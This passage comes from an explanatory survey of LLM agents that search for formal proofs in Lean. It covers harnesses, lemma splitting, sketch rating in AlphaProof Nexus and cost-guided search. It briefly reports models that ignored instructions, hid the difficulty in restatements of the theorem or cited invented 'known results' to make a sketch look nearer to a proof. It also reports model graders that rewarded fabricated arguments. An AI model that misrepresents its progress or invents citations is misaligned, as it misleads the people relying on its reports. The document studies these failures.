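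In the table, removing Loogle changed almost nothing, but the models could still search Mathlib's source files with the file tools. This tested only one search tool, so it doesn't confirm that library search matters least. AxProverBase's result is limited for a different reason, which is that Requena and colleagues added search last, when the notes already recorded lemma names from earlier rounds, and allowed only one batch of searches per round.

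Moalla and colleagues' results suggest that looking things up helps more when the model can act on the results immediately. They restricted h1 to editing and compiling, removing search, the REPL and the language server. With Gemini 3 Flash, h1 then solved 49 of the 100 PutnamBench problems that Requena and colleagues had used, down from 69. With Gemini 3.1 Pro on FATE-X, it solved 49 of 100, down from 63. Adding back any single search tool, or the REPL, recovered most of the loss, and removing any one tool from the full set lowered the score by at most four problems. A model can find a lemma's name either by searching for it or by guessing it and testing the guess in the REPL.

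Access to the informal proof made little difference. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 solved 204 of the 341 AutoformBench tasks with the textbook proof and 200 without it, and Gemini 3.7 Flash solved 136 and 133. Both models consulted the textbook in more than 93% of the runs where they had it. Arnal and colleagues think current models already have enough mathematical knowledge, which is consistent with the importance of running Lean.

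### Why revision differs from repeated sampling

Revision can succeed where sampling fails because each sampled proof has to get every detail right at once. Suppose a proof depends on 20 details, such as lemma names, and the model gets each one right 70% of the time. It gets all 20 right in about one of every 1,250 attempts. With 32 independent attempts, the chance that at least one is entirely correct is still only 2.5%.

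Now suppose Lean identifies every wrong detail, and the model keeps the right ones and retries the others with the same 70% chance of getting each one right. After five attempts, a given detail is still wrong with probability 0.3⁵, or 0.24%, and all 20 are right with probability 95%. The model succeeds more often because it no longer has to get everything right in one attempt, even though it is no better at Lean.

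Real proofs are harder to repair than the calculation assumes, because a syntax error can hide the errors after it, and the model may break a correct line while repairing another. More importantly, the calculation assumes that the approach is right. If it can't work, repairing its details is wasted effort, and a fresh attempt might have started from a better idea.

Klingner, Bladek and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of LLMs for Mathematical Formalization in Lean*, compared independent attempts with revision. They gave 14 models either 32 independent attempts at each theorem or up to 32 rounds of revision, in which the model saw only its previous proof and Lean's response. They used 50 problems from miniF2F and 50 from miniCTX, a benchmark whose theorems depend on definitions and lemmas given earlier in the file. Revision raised the success rate on miniF2F by 7.7 percentage points on average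 but lowered it on miniCTX by 1.4 points.

The averages hide large differences between models. On miniCTX, Claude Opus 4.7 gained 22 points from revision and Gemini 3 Flash lost 24. Klingner and colleagues suspect that smaller models lose track of earlier errors when the problems and error messages are long. That may be part of the reason, but Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of the two strongest models in the study, also lost eight points. Revision may also have kept some models on a bad approach, while independent attempts let them try others. Each problem counts for two points, so the smaller differences could be due to chance. The sampling setting also seems to have failed for two of the trained provers, so their 32 "independent" proofs were nearly identical, which makes revision look better for those models than it should.

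Klingner and colleagues' loop kept only one attempt in its history, so it doesn't show what revision can do with better memory. Revision also helped much more in the AxProverBase and AutoformBench tests, where the problems were harder and single attempts almost always failed. Once an attempt includes long revision, repeating the attempt adds little. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 43 or 44 of the 72 AutoformBench tasks in each of three runs, and the three runs together solved 45 different tasks.

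### Small edits, caching and reflection

Even among agents that revise their proofs, the details of the harness make a large difference. With Gemini 3 Flash and a limit of $20 per problem, AxProverBase solved 18 of the 100 PutnamBench problems, while h1 solved those 18 and 51 more. Moalla and colleagues examined the 51 problems that only h1 solved. The two agents called the proving model about equally often on these problems but used tokens very differently. The costs in the table are based on Gemini 3 Flash's prices of $3 per million tokens written, $0.50 per million read for the first time and $0.05 per million read from a cache.

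| Average per problem | AxProverBase | h1 |
|---|---|---|
| Calls to the proving model | 287 | 275 |
| Tokens written | 5.97 million | 0.63 million |
| Tokens read | 4.24 million | 23.13 million |
| Share read from cache | 0.04% | 78.8% |
| Cost | about $20 | about $5.25 |

h1 read more than five times as much text but cost about a quarter as much. Its model wrote short edits, while AxProverBase's model wrote a complete proof in every round, followed by a new set of notes. h1 also benefited from caching. When a call begins with the same text as the previous one, the provider can reuse its earlier processing of that text and charge a tenth of the usual price. A continuing conversation benefits from this at every turn, but a fresh prompt hardly does.

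Small edits and caching account for only part of the gap in problems solved. AxProverBase also lost many rounds to invalid imports, which h1 avoids by loading all of Mathlib at the start. On one 1972 Putnam problem, AxProverBase spent $20 on 287 failed builds, most of them caused by import or syntax errors. h1 solved the same problem for 15 cents with 20 edits, three REPL tests and one submission.

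Long conversations take little compute to continue, but they become unproductive. Moalla and colleagues varied the number of turns h1 takes before it writes notes and starts a new conversation.

| Turns before notes | PutnamBench problems solved (Gemini 3 Flash) | FATE-X problems solved (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 39 |
| 10 | 72 | 65 |
| 200 | 60 | 52 |

Restarting after every turn discards the cache and roughly doubles the cost per solved problem. With a restart every 200 turns, 86% of the input comes from the cache, but h1 solves fewer problems than with a restart every ten. Moalla and colleagues attribute this to "context rot", the tendency of models to perform worse as their input gets longer. Intervals of 10 and 50 turns gave similar results, so the exact interval doesn't matter much as long as it isn't extreme.

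With DeepSeek V4 Flash on the full PutnamBench, h1 solved 598 of 672 problems with reflection and 554 without it. Reflection also cut the estimated cost of reaching 554 from $1.96 to $0.69 per problem. After a rejection, h1 always starts another round with new notes, whereas a general coding agent may stop or repeat itself. On one FATE-X problem, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, equipped with h1's Lean tools, resubmitted the same file 170 times. h1 changed the file after each of 17 failures and solved the problem.

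More reasoning before each action can also reduce the total cost. With Gemini 3.1 Pro set to low reasoning effort, h1 solved 89 of the 100 PutnamBench problems at an average cost of $20.63. With high effort, it solved 99, and the average cost fell to $5.34 because it needed far fewer compilations. Similarly, Requena and colleagues found that raising Claude Opus 4.5's reasoning limit from 10,000 to 32,000 tokens helped as much as doubling the number of rounds, and cost less. Lean's feedback takes little compute to produce, but the model has to read it and write a response, so fewer mistakes save money even when Lean would have caught them all.

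## How do agents split a theorem into lemmas?

A refinement loop revises the whole proof at once, which gets harder as the proof gets longer. Many agents therefore start with a proof sketch that derives the theorem from a few unproved lemmas. The Lean sketch below is for the inequality 10a ≤ 28a² + 1, an example that *Draft, Sketch, and Prove* (Jiang, Welleck and colleagues, 2022) works out in Isabelle.

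```lean
theorem target (a : ℝ) : 10 * a ≤ 28 * a ^ 2 + 1 := by
  have h1 : 0 ≤ (a - 5 / 28) ^ 2 := by sorry
  have h2 : 28 * (a - 5 / 28) ^ 2 = 28 * a ^ 2 - 10 * a + 25 / 28 := by sorry
  linarith
```

The tactic `linarith` proves inequalities that follow from known ones by scaling and adding. The last line has no placeholder, so if the file compiles, Lean has confirmed that `h1` and `h2` together imply the theorem. The agent still has to prove the two claims, but it can now do so separately, and each takes a single tactic. If the model had proposed only the claim 0 ≤ a², `linarith` would have failed, revealing the flaw in the plan before the agent tried to prove that claim.

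*Prover Agent* (Baba, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows mathematically that splitting can also make repeated attempts more productive. Suppose a proof has six steps and a model gets each one right half the time. A complete proof then takes 64 attempts on average. If the proof is split into three lemmas of two steps each, each lemma takes four attempts on average, for a total of 12. An uneven split, with four steps in one lemma and one step in each of the others, takes 20. Splitting an easy theorem wastes attempts. If the model gets each step right 95% of the time, the complete proof takes 1.4 attempts on average, while the three two-step lemmas take 3.3 in total.

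These figures assume that the steps are independent, and they leave out the work of finding good lemmas and joining them. A refinement loop gets part of the same benefit, because it can keep the correct parts of a failed proof.

### One outline with automatic gap-filling

In 2022, language models were poor at writing formal proofs but could often outline an argument. Isabelle already had a strong tool for small steps, Sledgehammer, which passes a goal to several classical automated provers. Jiang and colleagues combined the two. First, a person or a language model drafts an informal proof. OpenAI's Codex, after seeing three worked examples, then turns the draft into an Isabelle outline with gaps. Finally, a program tries 11 common tactics on each gap, followed by Sledgehammer. If any gap stays open, the attempt fails and the method tries another outline, up to 100 per problem. The models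 get no information about which gap failed.

This method proved 39.3% of the miniF2F test problems with human-written drafts and 38.9% with drafts from Minerva, a Google model trained on mathematics. The tactics and Sledgehammer alone proved 20.9%, but with only one try per problem, while the full method had 100. Codex also had 100 tries when it wrote complete proofs instead of outlines, so it is a fairer comparison, and it proved 30.3%.

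A draft can be useful even if it is wrong. Jiang and colleagues read 50 of Minerva's drafts that had led to accepted proofs and found that 21 were incorrect or nonsensical. In 13 of these cases the automated prover had hardly needed the draft. In the other eight, Codex had corrected the faulty steps or left them out.

On one problem from the 1959 International Mathematical Olympiad, an informal proof drafted by the language model Minerva led to a formal proof, but the human solution did not. Jiang and colleagues suspect that the human solution left gaps too large for the automated prover to fill. Their method could not break such a gap into smaller steps, because it split each theorem only once.

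### Splitting a lemma again

*Hilbert* (Varambally, Voice and colleagues, 2025) can split a lemma further if it is still too hard. It uses a general-purpose model, Gemini 2.5 Pro in the best version, to propose lemmas, and a trained prover to try to prove them first. The trained prover starts by trying to prove the theorem itself four times. If all four attempts fail, Gemini looks up related Mathlib theorems, writes an informal proof and turns it into a Lean sketch in which every `have` ends in `sorry`. Gemini then restates each `have` claim as a separate theorem and writes a proof of the main theorem that uses them. Lean compiles all of this together before Hilbert starts proving the lemmas.

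The trained prover makes four attempts at each lemma. If all four fail, Gemini judges whether the lemma is true and correctly stated. Common faults are missing assumptions and quirks of Lean such as subtraction on natural numbers, where 3 − 5 equals 0. If Gemini finds a fault, it redoes the sketch to correct it. Otherwise it tries to write a short proof itself. It stops trying once a failed proof exceeds 30 lines, because a long proof suggests that the lemma needs splitting. Hilbert then splits the lemma in the same way as the theorem, up to five levels deep. If any lemma is still unproved at the end, Hilbert starts again with a new sketch.

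The trained prover goes first because it is cheaper to run than Gemini and because any proof it finds also shows that the lemma is true.

Without splitting, the trained prover solved 75% of the miniF2F test problems with four attempts at each. Hilbert solved 98.4% with up to two levels of splitting and 98.7% with three. The difference overstates the effect of splitting, because the prover scored 75% without Gemini's help and each extra level allows more attempts. But splitting does let a system do more work on a problem than fits in one conversation. The hardest miniF2F problem that this version solved took 22.8 million tokens, spread over many separate calls.

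Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Theorem-Proving Agent over Abstract Syntax Tree*, build the same idea into the proof format. Their Isabelle agent edits a tree in which every subgoal has its own proof state. The model can assign any subgoal to a subagent that works only on that branch.

### Lemmas that are not steps in the proof

A sketch requires a plan for the whole proof, and the model may not have one. Baba and colleagues' Prover Agent therefore also proposes lemmas that may never appear in the final proof. Suppose the task is to prove that n² + an is even whenever a is odd. The agent might first prove the special cases a = 1 and a = 3, because their proofs may suggest a general method.

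Prover Agent first tries to prove the theorem directly, with up to 50 new proofs and 50 revisions. If that fails, a small general-purpose model proposes three lemmas in ordinary language, and another model translates them into Lean. A trained prover then makes up to 20 attempts at each lemma. The agent drops any lemma it cannot prove and makes up to 100 more attempts at the theorem, with the proved lemmas in the prompt. The agent writes no sketch deriving the theorem from the lemmas, so Lean cannot confirm in advance that the lemmas are useful.

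In one example, a lemma about the case n = 3 quickly led the prover to a proof by induction. Without the lemmas, the prover also eventually tried induction but failed to work out the details.

The table gives the share of miniF2F test problems solved by the end of each stage. The results are from 2025 and use trained provers with 7 and 8 billion parameters. In the last column, the agent splits its attempts evenly between the two provers.

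| Stage | Total attempts | DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | Goedel-Prover-V2 | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First proof | 1 | 61.5% | 64.3% | 64.3% |
| More new proofs | 50 | 79.9% | 84.4% | 85.7% |
| Revision using Lean's errors | 100 | 82.0% | 85.7% | 86.9% |
| Lemmas and final proof | 260 | 82.8% | 86.5% | 88.1% |

The lemma stage added about one percentage point, which is two or three problems out of 244. The lemmas may not account for all of this gain, since 100 of the 160 attempts in that stage were further attempts at the theorem itself. However, Baba and colleagues report that revision had stopped producing new proofs by then. On the harder PutnamBench, the lemma stage brought a larger relative gain, from 20 to 25 solved problems out of 659, but the agent still solved less than 4% of the benchmark.

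### A graph of lemmas

Hilbert splits each lemma separately, so it can spend a long time on the branches of a bad plan. *Goedel-Architect* (Chung, Cai and colleagues, 2026) revises the whole plan at once. A language model writes a "blueprint", a Lean file that contains the theorem and all the definitions and lemmas leading up to it. Each lemma lists the other lemmas that its proof may use, so the file describes a graph. Prover agents then work on the lemmas in parallel. Each agent sees only its own lemma and the definitions and lemmas on that lemma's list.

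An agent that fails to prove a lemma has to report whether it thinks the lemma is false or just too hard, and suggest a repair. It can also prove that the lemma is false. The model uses the reports to revise the blueprint, keeping the lemmas that already have proofs. The first blueprint was enough to solve 200 of the 672 PutnamBench problems. After up to 16 revisions the total was 508, so most of the successes depended on revising the blueprint.

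False lemmas are common. The prover agents disproved at least one on 292 of the 672 problems. For a 1971 Putnam problem, the blueprint included a lemma stating that any non-decreasing, integer-valued function with f(mn) = f(m)f(n) is a power function. An agent disproved this with the function that is always zero. The next blueprint added the assumption f(1) = 1, which rules that function out.

A 1985 Putnam problem shows what happens when a lemma is true but too hard. The lemma said that a polynomial x⁵ + … with five distinct integer roots must have more than two nonzero coefficients. The prover agent used up its budget on low-level rewriting, but its report set out the right argument. With at most two nonzero coefficients, the polynomial can take only four forms:

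- x⁵ has no root except 0.
- x⁵ + a has at most one integer root.
- x⁵ + ax has at most three integer roots.
- x⁵ + axᵏ, with k at least 2, has 0 as a repeated root.

None of these has five distinct integer roots. The next blueprint had a lemma for each case, and the agents proved all of the new lemmas in one pass.

Compiling a blueprint verifies less than compiling one of Hilbert's sketches, because the blueprint's main theorem also has a placeholder instead of a proof. Lean checks that the statements are well formed, and a program checks that the graph has no circular dependencies and that every lemma leads to the theorem. If the lemmas are not enough to prove the theorem, this shows up only when a prover agent tries to prove it from them.

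*Turing Agent* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) requires an agent that proposes to split a claim to prove in Lean that the new lemmas imply the claim before any work on the lemmas begins. Other agents can then work on the lemmas in parallel and split them further under the same rule. One theorem from theoretical computer science took about a hundred auxiliary claims.

Goedel-Architect sometimes can't find a workable plan on its own. Chung and colleagues studied nine competition problems that it had failed to solve in 4 to 12 runs each. It solved all nine once the blueprint started from an informal proof by Gemini 3.1 Pro. But the nine exclude problems that stayed unsolved even with an informal proof, including one from the 2025 Putnam, so this result overstates how often such proofs help. Gemini was also a stronger model than DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which wrote the blueprints. More capable models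 may need this help less, as the AutoformBench runs without textbook proofs suggested.

### The proof of Erdős problem 125

AlphaProof Nexus, a Google DeepMind system, used a sketch to settle a problem that had been open since 1996. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, 2026) includes a record of the successful run. Gemini 3.1 Pro writes and edits the sketch, and it can send unproved goals to AlphaProof, which returns a proof, a disproof or a failure message for each one.

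Set A contains the whole numbers whose base-3 digits are all 0 or 1, and set B contains those whose base-4 digits are all 0 or 1. A + B is the set of all sums of a number from A and a number from B. The problem is to determine whether A + B has positive lower density, which means, roughly, that the share of numbers up to N that belong to A + B stays above some fixed positive level as N grows.

Gemini answered no and wrote a sketch with four goals. Three were bounds on the sizes of the sets. The fourth, `independent_bases_zero_density`, was that the lower density of A + B is zero. AlphaProof worked on them for ten minutes and proved the three bounds but not the fourth goal. Nearly all of the difficulty remained, because the fourth goal was almost the same as the theorem.

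Gemini described the failed lemma as "too monolithic" and split it into three. The first new lemma, `exists_k_m_ratio_close`, states that there are powers of 3 and 4 whose ratio is as close to 1 as desired. The second, `gap_at_aligned_scale`, concerns the gaps in A + B near such powers. The third is the original lemma, now with a proof that builds on the other two. After a few more edits, Gemini called AlphaProof again, and all six goals had proofs less than three minutes later.

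An example with small numbers shows why this split works. The powers 3⁵ = 243 and 4⁴ = 256 are close together. Below 243, the largest number in A is 121 and the largest in B is 85. These add up to 206, so A + B contains none of the numbers from 207 to 242. Similar gaps appear at larger scales wherever a power of 3 nearly equals a power of 4. The full proof shows that there is always a larger scale at which the density is at least 1% lower. Repeating this step brings the density as close to zero as desired. The original lemma required AlphaProof to find this whole argument, while each new lemma required only part of it.

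AlphaProof on its own solved none of the nine Erdős problems that the full system solved, even with about 64 hours of TPU time on each, so it needed Gemini's lemmas. Gemini also solved all nine without AlphaProof, using a simple refinement loop, though at a higher cost on this problem.

### Sketches that compile without making progress

AlphaProof Nexus attempted 353 Erdős problems, and most of its sketches never became proofs. Tsoukalas and colleagues examined the sketches that the system had rated highest for a random sample of the unsolved problems. In many of these sketches, one lemma restated the theorem in slightly different words and contained the whole difficulty, even though the model had been instructed not to do this. Other sketches relied on unproved lemmas that the model described as known results from the mathematical literature, but the researchers found that these results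 were invented.

The inequality from the start of this section shows how a restatement gets past Lean:

```lean
lemma key (a : ℝ) : 0 ≤ 28 * a ^ 2 - 10 * a + 1 := by sorry

theorem target (a : ℝ) : 10 * a ≤ 28 * a ^ 2 + 1 := by
  have h := key a
  linarith
```

This file compiles because `key` implies the theorem. Lean checks only that implication, not whether the lemma is easier to prove than the theorem. Here the lemma is no easier, because the model has only moved 10a to the other side.

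Lean accepts a sketch that relies on an invented lemma, because a proof can use any lemma whose proof is the placeholder `sorry`, whether or not the lemma is true. A false lemma can make the rest of the sketch easier to prove, since anything follows from a contradiction. This can't get a false theorem accepted, because the validator rejects any proof that still contains a placeholder. But an agent can waste a lot of computing time on such a sketch, and the number of closed goals will make the sketch look closer to a proof than it is.

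Trying to disprove lemmas, as Goedel-Architect and AlphaProof Nexus do, can expose some of the invented results, but not a restatement of a true theorem, because that is also true. A restatement can still be a useful step. The lemma that AlphaProof could not prove in the Erdős 125 run was close to a restatement, and Gemini then found a way to split it. Jiang and colleagues' Isabelle proof of the inequality also begins by moving 10a to the other side, then continues with steps that make the problem easier.

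In long projects, agents can also prove lemmas that have little to do with the theorem. *LeanMarathon* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) calls this goal drift. Its system translates research papers into Lean, and it proved 258 lemmas and theorems to formalise seven main results from two papers. To limit drift, one agent writes the blueprint and another checks that the main statements match those in the paper. Other agents start proving lemmas only after this check, beginning with those that depend on no unproved lemma. If they find a faulty lemma, a separate agent repairs that part of the blueprint.

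Turing Agent requires lemmas to imply the claim above them, but Chen and colleagues found that it still proved some lemmas that the final proof didn't use. The rule also doesn't ensure that a lemma matches the informal argument, so a misread definition can misdirect all the work that builds on it. Having a model review every lemma would take a lot of compute, so the agents request a review only when they are unsure what a statement means or when a change might alter the argument.

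## How can search be guided when a proof only passes or fails?

Suppose an agent has two unfinished proof sketches for the same theorem, one with a single placeholder and one with five. Both compile, and Lean's response doesn't show which is closer to completion. Counting placeholders doesn't help, because the single gap may be as hard as the theorem itself, while each of the five may need only one tactic.

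An agent that works alone can always continue from its latest version, as AxProverBase and h1 do, so it doesn't have to choose between versions. The choice matters more when many agents work on a theorem at once. AlphaProof Nexus, the Google DeepMind system that settled Erdős problem 125, can run up to 3,000 episodes on one problem, and each episode may end with a new sketch. Its design comes from AlphaEvolve, an earlier system that improves computer programs by repeatedly modifying the best ones. AlphaEvolve can compare programs by measurements such as running time. Unfinished proofs have no such measurement, so Tsoukalas and colleagues have a language model compare sketches, then convert the comparisons into scores.

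### A shared pool of sketches

In the full version of AlphaProof Nexus, ten prover subagents run in parallel and share a pool of sketches. Each subagent repeats this cycle:

1. A controller program selects a parent sketch from the pool, along with two others for inspiration.
2. The program builds a prompt from the theorem, the parent's Lean code and informal plan, and AlphaProof's results on earlier attempts. It sometimes adds a random instruction, such as to combine earlier ideas or "try a completely new approach".
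3. Gemini 3.1 Pro revises the parent, with up to 90 edits and five calls to AlphaProof.
4. The program checks that the new sketch compiles and that the theorem is unchanged, then sends the remaining goals to AlphaProof.
5. If every goal now has a proof, SafeVerify checks the whole file and the search ends. Otherwise the sketch joins the pool, together with AlphaProof's feedback on each goal.

### From rankings to ratings

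While the provers work, other subagents use a cheaper model, Gemini 3.0 Flash, to rate the sketches in the pool. In each call, the model ranks seven sketches by clarity of strategy, plausibility of the remaining goals and novelty. A larger group would give more information per call but lengthen the prompt, and Tsoukalas and colleagues found seven a good compromise.

The program then has to combine many small rankings into one rating per sketch. It uses the Plackett–Luce model, which gives each sketch an unknown positive strength. The chance that a sketch comes first in a group is its strength divided by the total strength of the group. The chance of coming second follows the same rule among the sketches that remain. If sketches A, B and C have strengths 4, 2 and 1, the ranking A, B, C has probability 4/7 × 2/3, or about 38%. The program works backwards from the rankings it has seen to the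 strengths that could have produced them. It draws 1,000 samples of these possible strengths, averages them for each sketch and converts the average to a rating:

rating = 1200 + 400 log₁₀(strength)

This works like the Elo ratings that chess players use. A strength of 1 gives a rating of 1200, and a strength of 10 gives 1600. A sketch rated 1600 should beat one rated 1200 in 10 out of 11 direct comparisons. A rating only compares a sketch with others for the same theorem. It doesn't estimate the chance of finding a proof, since all of the sketches may be hopeless.

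To choose which sketches to compare, the program draws a possible strength at random for each sketch and picks the one with the highest draw. It does this seven times, replacing any duplicate with a sketch whose strength is especially uncertain. Most comparisons therefore involve sketches that might be among the best, and the program uses few calls to rank the weak ones.

### Choosing which sketch to revise

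If the provers always revised the top-rated sketch, one mistaken rating could absorb the whole budget. The program therefore takes the 64 highest-rated sketches, rescales their ratings to run from 0 to 1, and selects the sketch with the highest value of this formula:

selection score = q + c · √(total visits) / (v + 1)

Here q is the rescaled rating and v is the number of times the program has selected the sketch. The total is the number of visits to all 64 sketches combined, and c is 0.2. The second term is a bonus for sketches the program has rarely selected. With 100 total visits, the square root is 10, and two sketches might compare as follows.

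| Sketch | q | Visits | Bonus | Selection score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 19 | 0.2 × 10/20 = 0.1 | 1.0 |
| B | 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 × 10/2 = 1.0 | 1.5 |

The program selects B despite its lower rating. If these were the only two candidates and their ratings stayed the same, it would select B three times in a row before returning to A. A sketch with no visits would get a bonus of 2.0 and be selected before both, even if it had the lowest rating in the top 64. Early in a search, then, the ratings mainly determine which sketches enter the top 64. Later the bonuses shrink, and the ratings have more influence on which sketches the provers keep revising.

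The formula resembles PUCT, the rule that Lample and colleagues used to choose tactics. In tactic search, Q changes when the search solves a goal or runs out of options for it, whereas q in AlphaProof Nexus comes entirely from the rankings.

The pool seems to help mainly by coordinating parallel work. When Tsoukalas and colleagues ran the full system with only one prover subagent, it did worse than a basic agent that always continued from its own last sketch.

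### Proofs, disproofs and the goal cache

AlphaProof gives the system information that doesn't depend on opinion. Here it runs a quick tactic search, typically limited to 400 simulations per goal, without the extra training on problem variants that it used at the Olympiad. The program inserts AlphaProof's proofs into the sketch and adds its disproofs and failure messages to a later prompt.

When a short search fails to prove a goal, the goal may be false, or it may be true but too hard for that search. Splitting it into smaller steps may help, but only if it is true. A disproof shows that the goal is false, so the sketch cannot be completed as it stands and the model needs to change the goal.

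A disproof can save a lot of work, as it did in Goedel-Architect's attempt at a 1989 Putnam problem. The blueprint contained a lemma that doubling a number adds a zero at the end of its list of binary digits. That is correct for numbers as people write them, but Lean's library lists the lowest digit first, so 5 is 1, 0, 1 and 10 is 0, 1, 0, 1, with the new zero at the front. The prover agent disproved the lemma using 5 as the counterexample. In the next blueprint, the model corrected this lemma and a similar one about multiplying by four, and replaced a chain of later lemmas that relied on the wrong order. Chung and colleagues found between one and four disproved lemmas on each problem where disproofs occurred.

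Formal disproofs take computing time, so some systems rely on a model's judgment instead. *LongCat-Flash-Prover* (2026) uses a model to judge whether each goal is provable, and the search abandons goals labeled unprovable. *Seed-Prover 1.5* (2025) uses a similar check to train a model that writes proof sketches. A second model checks each lemma for errors in natural language, and a single invalid lemma causes the whole sketch to be rejected. The paper reports that this takes less computing time than disproving lemmas formally. However, a wrong judgment can discard a provable goal, and the error goes uncorrected because Lean does not check the judgment.

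AlphaProof Nexus reduces the computation needed for formal checking with a cache that all the subagents share. For each goal, the program computes a code from the exact assumptions and statement. If AlphaProof has already proved or disproved that goal for any earlier sketch, the program reuses the result. For example, two sketches for Erdős problem 125 might need the same bound on the size of set A, and AlphaProof would have to prove it only once. The match must be exact, so an equivalent goal in a different form requires a new search.

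### Why plausible sketches can mislead the search

A sketch can get a high rating because it looks plausible, even if it is far from a proof. On problems that AlphaProof Nexus failed to solve, many of the top-rated sketches hid the difficulty in a restatement of the theorem or relied on invented results. Such sketches can score well on the raters' criteria because a restatement leaves a clear outline with one gap, and an invented theorem makes the gap look like a known fact. The high rating then leads the provers to revise the sketch, and the new versions may keep the flaw.

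Collecting more rankings measures the raters' preferences more precisely but doesn't correct them when they are wrong. Suppose the raters put a polished sketch with an invented lemma above a messy but sound one in nine comparisons out of ten. The Plackett–Luce model will assign the polished sketch nine times the strength of the sound one, a rating gap of about 382 points.

Studies of models as graders of informal proofs have found similar biases. *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026) describes a solution that sets up a graph incorrectly and then applies Hall's theorem, a standard result about matching, to it. The incorrect setup makes the later step meaningless, but a model grader gave credit for each part separately. Repeated samples from the grader gave similar marks, so a majority vote would not have corrected the grade.

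*QEDBENCH* (2026) includes university problems whose statements are false. On one about minimum spanning trees, model graders deducted marks from solvers who correctly pointed out the false part. On another in abstract algebra, human graders gave zero to solutions that missed the error, while model graders rewarded invented arguments for the false statement.

These graders read complete proofs in ordinary language. Lean has already checked everything in a Lean sketch except the placeholders, so many of the errors that fooled the graders can't occur there. But the rater still has to judge the unproved lemmas, and a false lemma with a convincing description closely resembles the statements that the graders in *QEDBENCH* accepted.

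A model's judgement may still be better than none. *Compiler-Guided Adaptive Proof Search with Cross-Model Synergy on Context-Dependent Theorem Proving* (Liu, Yu and He, 2026) tests a judge that compares failed proofs. A general-purpose model and a trained prover each write a proof. If both proofs fail, the judge reads them along with Lean's errors and keeps the proof that looks easier to repair. After each revision, the judge decides whether to replace the old version with the new one. After several rejections in a row, the system starts again with new proofs.

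Some failed proofs are easier to repair than others, so such a judge has something useful to detect. For one theorem, Liu and colleagues took ten failed proofs and made five separate attempts to repair each. Some could usually be repaired within a few rounds, while others rarely led to a proof within 32. But using the judge to choose between proofs raised the share of theorems solved only slightly, from 57.16% with random choice to 59.28%, at about the same cost.

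In successful runs, the judge rejected 50.4% of revisions, about the same share as a coin toss would, so the rejection rate is no evidence that the judge recognises progress. Liu and colleagues take the rate as a sign that revision often makes a proof worse, but they also warn that the judge's choices may not reflect true progress.

### Predicting what a proof will cost

Opinions about plausibility are hard to check during a search, so *LEVER* (Jain, Yao and colleagues, 2026) uses predictions that the search can compare with what happens. For each open goal, a model predicts which of seven dollar ranges the cost of the proof will fall into.

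LEVER can keep several plans for the same goal, and it works on the one with the lowest predicted cost. Only one plan has to succeed, but every lemma in that plan must be proved, so a plan's predicted cost is the sum of its lemmas' predicted costs. If one plan has two lemmas predicted to cost $0.10 and $0.30, and another has a single lemma predicted to cost $0.25, LEVER starts with the second plan.

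After an attempt at a goal, LEVER updates its estimate of what a fresh attempt would cost:

log(new estimate) = (n · log(prediction) + sum of log(costs so far)) / (n + k)

Here k is the number of attempts with a known cost, and n is the weight of the original prediction, measured in attempts. Suppose the prediction was $0.10, the first attempt cost $0.40 and n is 1. The new estimate is then √(0.10 × 0.40), or $0.20. A failed attempt provides no cost to average, so LEVER raises the estimate by a fixed factor instead. It tries a new plan only if the predicted saving exceeds the normal variation between attempts.

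Jain and colleagues compared LEVER with a strong agent that keeps the whole proof in one conversation. Both used DeepSeek-V4-Flash on 80 PutnamBench problems, with a limit of $3 per problem. LEVER solved 96.3% at an average cost of $0.95, and the other agent solved 80.0% at $1.44. These costs assume that both agents read the same share of their input from a cache. At the actual costs, the other agent solved 86.3%.

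The predictions may account for little of this difference. Jain and colleagues attribute the savings to shorter conversations, since LEVER starts a separate one for each lemma. LEVER read 17.9 million tokens per problem, compared with 42.0 million for the other agent. On a 1972 Putnam problem, LEVER rejected its first plan on predictions alone and then solved the problem with a plan it expected to take less computation, but such cases were rare.

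Another of their experiments shows how a biased prediction can misdirect a search. They used LEVER to look for proofs that cite few library results from outside the theorem's subject. At first they predicted zero outside citations for every open goal, because a proof may need none. Every untried plan then looked better than the existing ones, so LEVER kept requesting new plans and the search grew huge. Predicting four outside citations for each open goal avoided this. Raters who treat an unproved lemma as easy cause much the same problem, because the least developed sketches leave the most work to underestimate.

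### How accurate does a score need to be?

Sonoda and colleagues study this question mathematically by treating proving as an attempt to reach a state with no goals left to prove within a limited number of steps. A state consists of the remaining goals, the assumptions available for each, and messages from the verifier, a program such as Lean that checks every step. The prover, the system that searches for the proof, chooses a step, such as applying a tactic or a lemma, and the verifier's response determines the next state.

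Sonoda and colleagues focus on "statistical provability", the probability that a particular prover succeeds within the limit, averaged over the theorems it receives. A theorem may have a proof that a given prover almost never finds. Although proof search is intractable in the worst case, a prover can do well on the theorems people give it because libraries and benchmarks reuse definitions and patterns of argument, so it can learn which steps tend to work. Their explanation applies only to such collections of theorems, not to worst cases.

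Their main theorem gives the bound from the discussion of tactic search, 2 × ε × the average number of steps, for a prover that always takes the highest-scoring step. The factor of 2 is there because a bad step's score can be too high by ε while the best step's score is too low by ε, so one choice loses at most 2ε. A failed attempt counts as the full step limit. Suppose a prover solves half of its theorems in ten steps each and reaches a 100-step limit on the rest. The average is 55, and with ε = 0.01 the bound allows a loss of 110 percentage points, which is no restriction because the loss can't exceed 100.

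The bound is also very loose when the verifier, like Lean, always responds to the same step in the same way. A step's true value is then 1 if a proof is still reachable after it and 0 if not. If every estimate is within 0.4 of the truth, good steps score at least 0.6 and bad steps at most 0.4, so the prover never takes a bad step when a good one is available. In the earlier example, with an error of 0.01 and attempts of 20 steps, the bound allowed a loss of 40 points, but the actual loss would be zero. A loss requires an error of at least 0.5 somewhere, and with an error that large the bound is 100% or more for any attempt that averages at least one step. In this model, failures come from dead-end steps that look promising rather than from an accumulation of small scoring errors.

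Sonoda and colleagues also analyse where scoring errors come from. The scoring model may be too simple, the training examples may not cover the states the prover reaches, and the success labels may be noisy. Noise is easier to reduce than poor coverage. Halving the noise takes about four times as many trial runs per example, while halving the coverage error takes roughly 1,000 times as many examples if states vary along ten independent dimensions.

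The theorem depends on several strong assumptions:

- **The best step is always among the candidates.** If the model never proposes the number n! + 1 in a proof that needs it, perfect scoring won't help.
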